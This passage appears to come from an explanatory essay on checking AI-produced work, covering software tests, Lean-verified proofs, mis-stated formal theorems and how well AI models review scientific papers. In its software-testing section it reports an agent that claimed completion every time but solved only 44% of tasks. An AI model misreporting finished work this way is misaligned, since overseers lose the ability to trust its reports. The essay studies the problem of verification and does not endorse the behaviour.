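Explanations can help if they make the answer easier to check. If a draft states that a refund deadline has passed and links to the date in the customer's file, the clerk can confirm it in seconds. A paragraph arguing that the refusal is fair would instead give the clerk more to read and another reason to agree. This may be part of why explanations had mixed results in the experiments that Vaccaro, Berger and their colleagues analysed. Participants in the study by Islam and colleagues also asked for clearer links between the AI's claims and the evidence.

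### Software tests and formal proof

A machine check can save far more time than a better screen, because no person has to look at each item. Programmers have long used automatic tests, which run a program on a chosen input and compare the result with the right answer. Once someone has written a test, running it on every later version takes almost no effort.

A passed test shows only that the program works on the inputs someone chose. Jarmak points out that a reviewer may see that the tests passed without knowing whether they covered the behaviour that matters. If the same AI writes both the program and its tests, one misunderstanding can cause errors in both. An agent's report that it has finished is even weaker evidence. In one set of trials Jarmak describes, a model submitted work every time, but an independent check found that it had solved the task in only 44% of cases.

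Mathematics allows a much stronger check. Software such as Lean checks every step of a formal proof against the basic rules of logic. Hales (2026) explains in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* how quickly the effort needed to write such proofs has fallen. The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, took about 20 years of human work. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that its AI had formalised a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, producing 13 million lines of Lean code.

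Lean checks all 13 million lines, so nobody has to read them, which no one could do carefully anyway. It can check a proof of any length, although it may need a large computer. The mathematician who writes the Xena blog tried to check the Fermat proof, but the computer quickly ran out of memory. Anthropic then lent a machine with 96 processor cores, which completed the check.

### Knowing that a proof is correct and understanding it

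In November 2026 the startup Physical Superintelligence (PSI) announced a proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, a well-known problem about quantum computers. The conjecture implies that a quantum computer can't answer yes-or-no questions about random strings of 0s and 1s with exponentially fewer looks at the string than an ordinary computer needs. According to PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026), its system, which ran an unreleased Anthropic model, had a complete proof on the third day, and Lean accepted it. Four computer scientists who had recently proved a special case then studied the proof and wrote a shorter account for other experts.

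Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis posed a conjecture that AI later proved. Aaronson writes in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* (2026) that he believed the proof before understanding it because Lean, a program that checks proofs, had certified it and human experts had gone through it and understood it. The certificate was useful because an earlier attempt by people, which Aaronson had written about in 2019, turned out to be wrong.

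A proof can be formally verified without people understanding it. A month earlier, OpenAI had released 722 mathematics papers written by its AI, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a famous problem about how hard it is to find even approximate solutions. Aaronson (2026) reported the next day in *The Mathocalypse* that this proof had a Lean certificate but that almost no human had understood any of the released proofs. Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the problem for years, could not read the paper without AI help.

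A person can know that a theorem is true without being able to say why. Some mathematicians would not call this knowledge. Benjamin Friedman believes results that Lean has verified, but he calls this "basically an appeal to authority" in Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026). This standard seems too strict for most purposes, since people rely on calculators in the same way. Anyone with a big enough computer can also repeat Lean's check.

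Understanding a proof is still useful after the certificate has shown that it is correct, because experts can then use its ideas on other problems and explain what follows from it. After PSI's announcement, one computer scientist told 137,000 followers that "the dream of quantum supremacy is dead". Aaronson replied that the theorem rules out only one kind of quantum advantage, which researchers had already expected not to exist. Lean could not have caught this mistake, because it concerned the theorem's meaning. Machine checking has removed most of the backlog of proofs to verify in mathematics, but there is still a long backlog of results to understand, and Aaronson wondered when, if ever, people would have time to digest all the new ones.

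### Checking what the machine has proved

People also have to check that the formal statement matches what they meant. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives a simple example. Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. Someone might write this in Lean for all "natural numbers", but that statement is false because Lean's natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

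Lean would never accept a proof of that version, so people would soon notice the mistake. A wrong statement is more dangerous when it is true. If a mistake adds a condition that no number can meet, the theorem becomes trivially true, and Lean will accept a one-line proof.

Such slips are common. *Formal Conjectures* (2026) describes a public collection of formal statements and lists causes as small as a missing bracket. *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (Browning, Ledvinka and colleagues, 2026) reports that by October 2026 the collection held 3,604 statements and its maintainers had accepted 511 corrections. Browning and colleagues also wrote 50 formal statements by hand and reviewed each one in depth. AI systems then audited them and found mistakes in 11. The experts who made these mistakes knew both the mathematics and Lean, and they were looking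 for this kind of error.

AI audits have missed such mistakes too. *AI4SLT* (2026) describes three false statements that survived several rounds of an AI's own checks. The AI kept restructuring its proofs until a person found counterexamples to the statements themselves.

Sometimes a formal proof is correct but proves less than a reader might assume. Xena reports that for about 38 of the 290 OpenAI theorems with Lean code, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never claimed that it did, but someone who saw only that a paper came "with Lean code" could easily assume so. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026) warns that a correct formal proof does not show that the written proof it came from is correct, because the AI may have changed something in translation.

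Checking a statement usually takes far less time than checking a proof, but not always. The startup Axiom has formally proved the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem whose original proof fills more than ten thousand pages. The definitions needed to understand the formal statement take up about 5,600 lines, and Xena's author has not met anyone who claims to have checked the hardest of them. The best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it, which is reasonable evidence because a slightly wrong version of such an intricate theorem would probably be false.

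Lean itself can also contain errors, and its developers have fixed one that could have let it accept a false proof. This is a smaller worry than a wrong statement, because one repair to Lean protects every proof, while each new theorem needs its own statement, which could be wrong.

The larger limit is that most work has no formal specification to check it against. A program can confirm that a letter quotes the right deadline, but nobody can define in logic what makes a good reply to a worried patient.

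### AI systems that review other work

AI reviewers can check work that has no formal definition of correctness, including scientific papers. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) tested how well they do this by comparing AI reviews with the original human reviews of 82 papers from *Nature* and related journals. Three AI models reviewed the same manuscripts, with access to the supplementary files and code. Forty-five scientists then spent 469 hours rating 2,960 separate criticisms from the human and AI reviews.

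| Reviewer | Criticisms that were correct | Criticisms that were correct, significant and well supported |
|---|---|---|
| Best human reviewer of each paper | 92.3% | 48.2% |
| Worst human reviewer of each paper | 79.1% | 36.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 50.2% |

The AI reviewers were wrong more often than the best human but made fewer trivial points. The researchers limited each model to five criticisms per paper, while human reviewers averaged almost nine, so having to choose their strongest points may partly explain the models' good scores in the last column. About a quarter of the AI criticisms were ones that no human had made, and 82% of those were correct.

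The models often made the same points as each other. When Kim and colleagues compared criticisms from two AI reviewers of the same paper, 21.0% of the pairs made the same criticism of the same thing, against 3.1% for two human reviewers. Another AI model judged which criticisms matched, and the researchers corrected the figures for its known error rate.

This overlap limits what extra AI reviewers can add. One AI reviewer raised 26.9% of the points that human reviewers had made. Three such reviewers working independently would together raise about 61% (1 − 0.731³), but the three models raised 46.3%. Some shortfall is normal, because some flaws are easier to spot than others. But using models from three different companies did not make the reviewers independent.

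If each AI reviewer catches 80% of the errors in a paper and their misses are independent, three reviewers together would miss only 0.8% (0.2³). But there may be errors that no model can detect, perhaps because all of them learned the same mistaken belief from similar texts. If these make up 10% of the errors, each reviewer could still catch 80% overall by finding eight-ninths of the rest. Three reviewers would then miss about 10.1%, and a hundred would still miss 10%.

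An organisation that multiplies its reviewers' individual miss rates will underestimate how many mistakes get past all of them. It can measure this by planting known errors in the work they review.

The overlap in the study may be larger than necessary because all three models worked from the same instructions, whereas journal editors often choose human reviewers for their different expertise. Telling one model to check the statistics and another to check the code might broaden their coverage, though it would not help with mistakes that no model can recognise.

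Mixing people and AI looks more promising. The points an AI reviewer raised overlapped with a human reviewer's only slightly more than two humans' points did with each other. A journal that replaced one human reviewer with an AI would lose little variety, but if it replaced all of them, authors would miss about half of the points that people now raise. The second reviewer also has to be good at catching errors, even if its mistakes differ from the first reviewer's, which is why Anthropic's testers would have added so little to its classifier.

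AI reviews also need checking. The three models together made about 13 criticisms per paper, about two of them wrong. Many of these errors occurred because the models lacked knowledge of a specialty's standard methods or failed to track details across a long paper and its supplementary files. An editor from another specialty could easily believe the first kind of error, and someone would have to read the files to catch the second.
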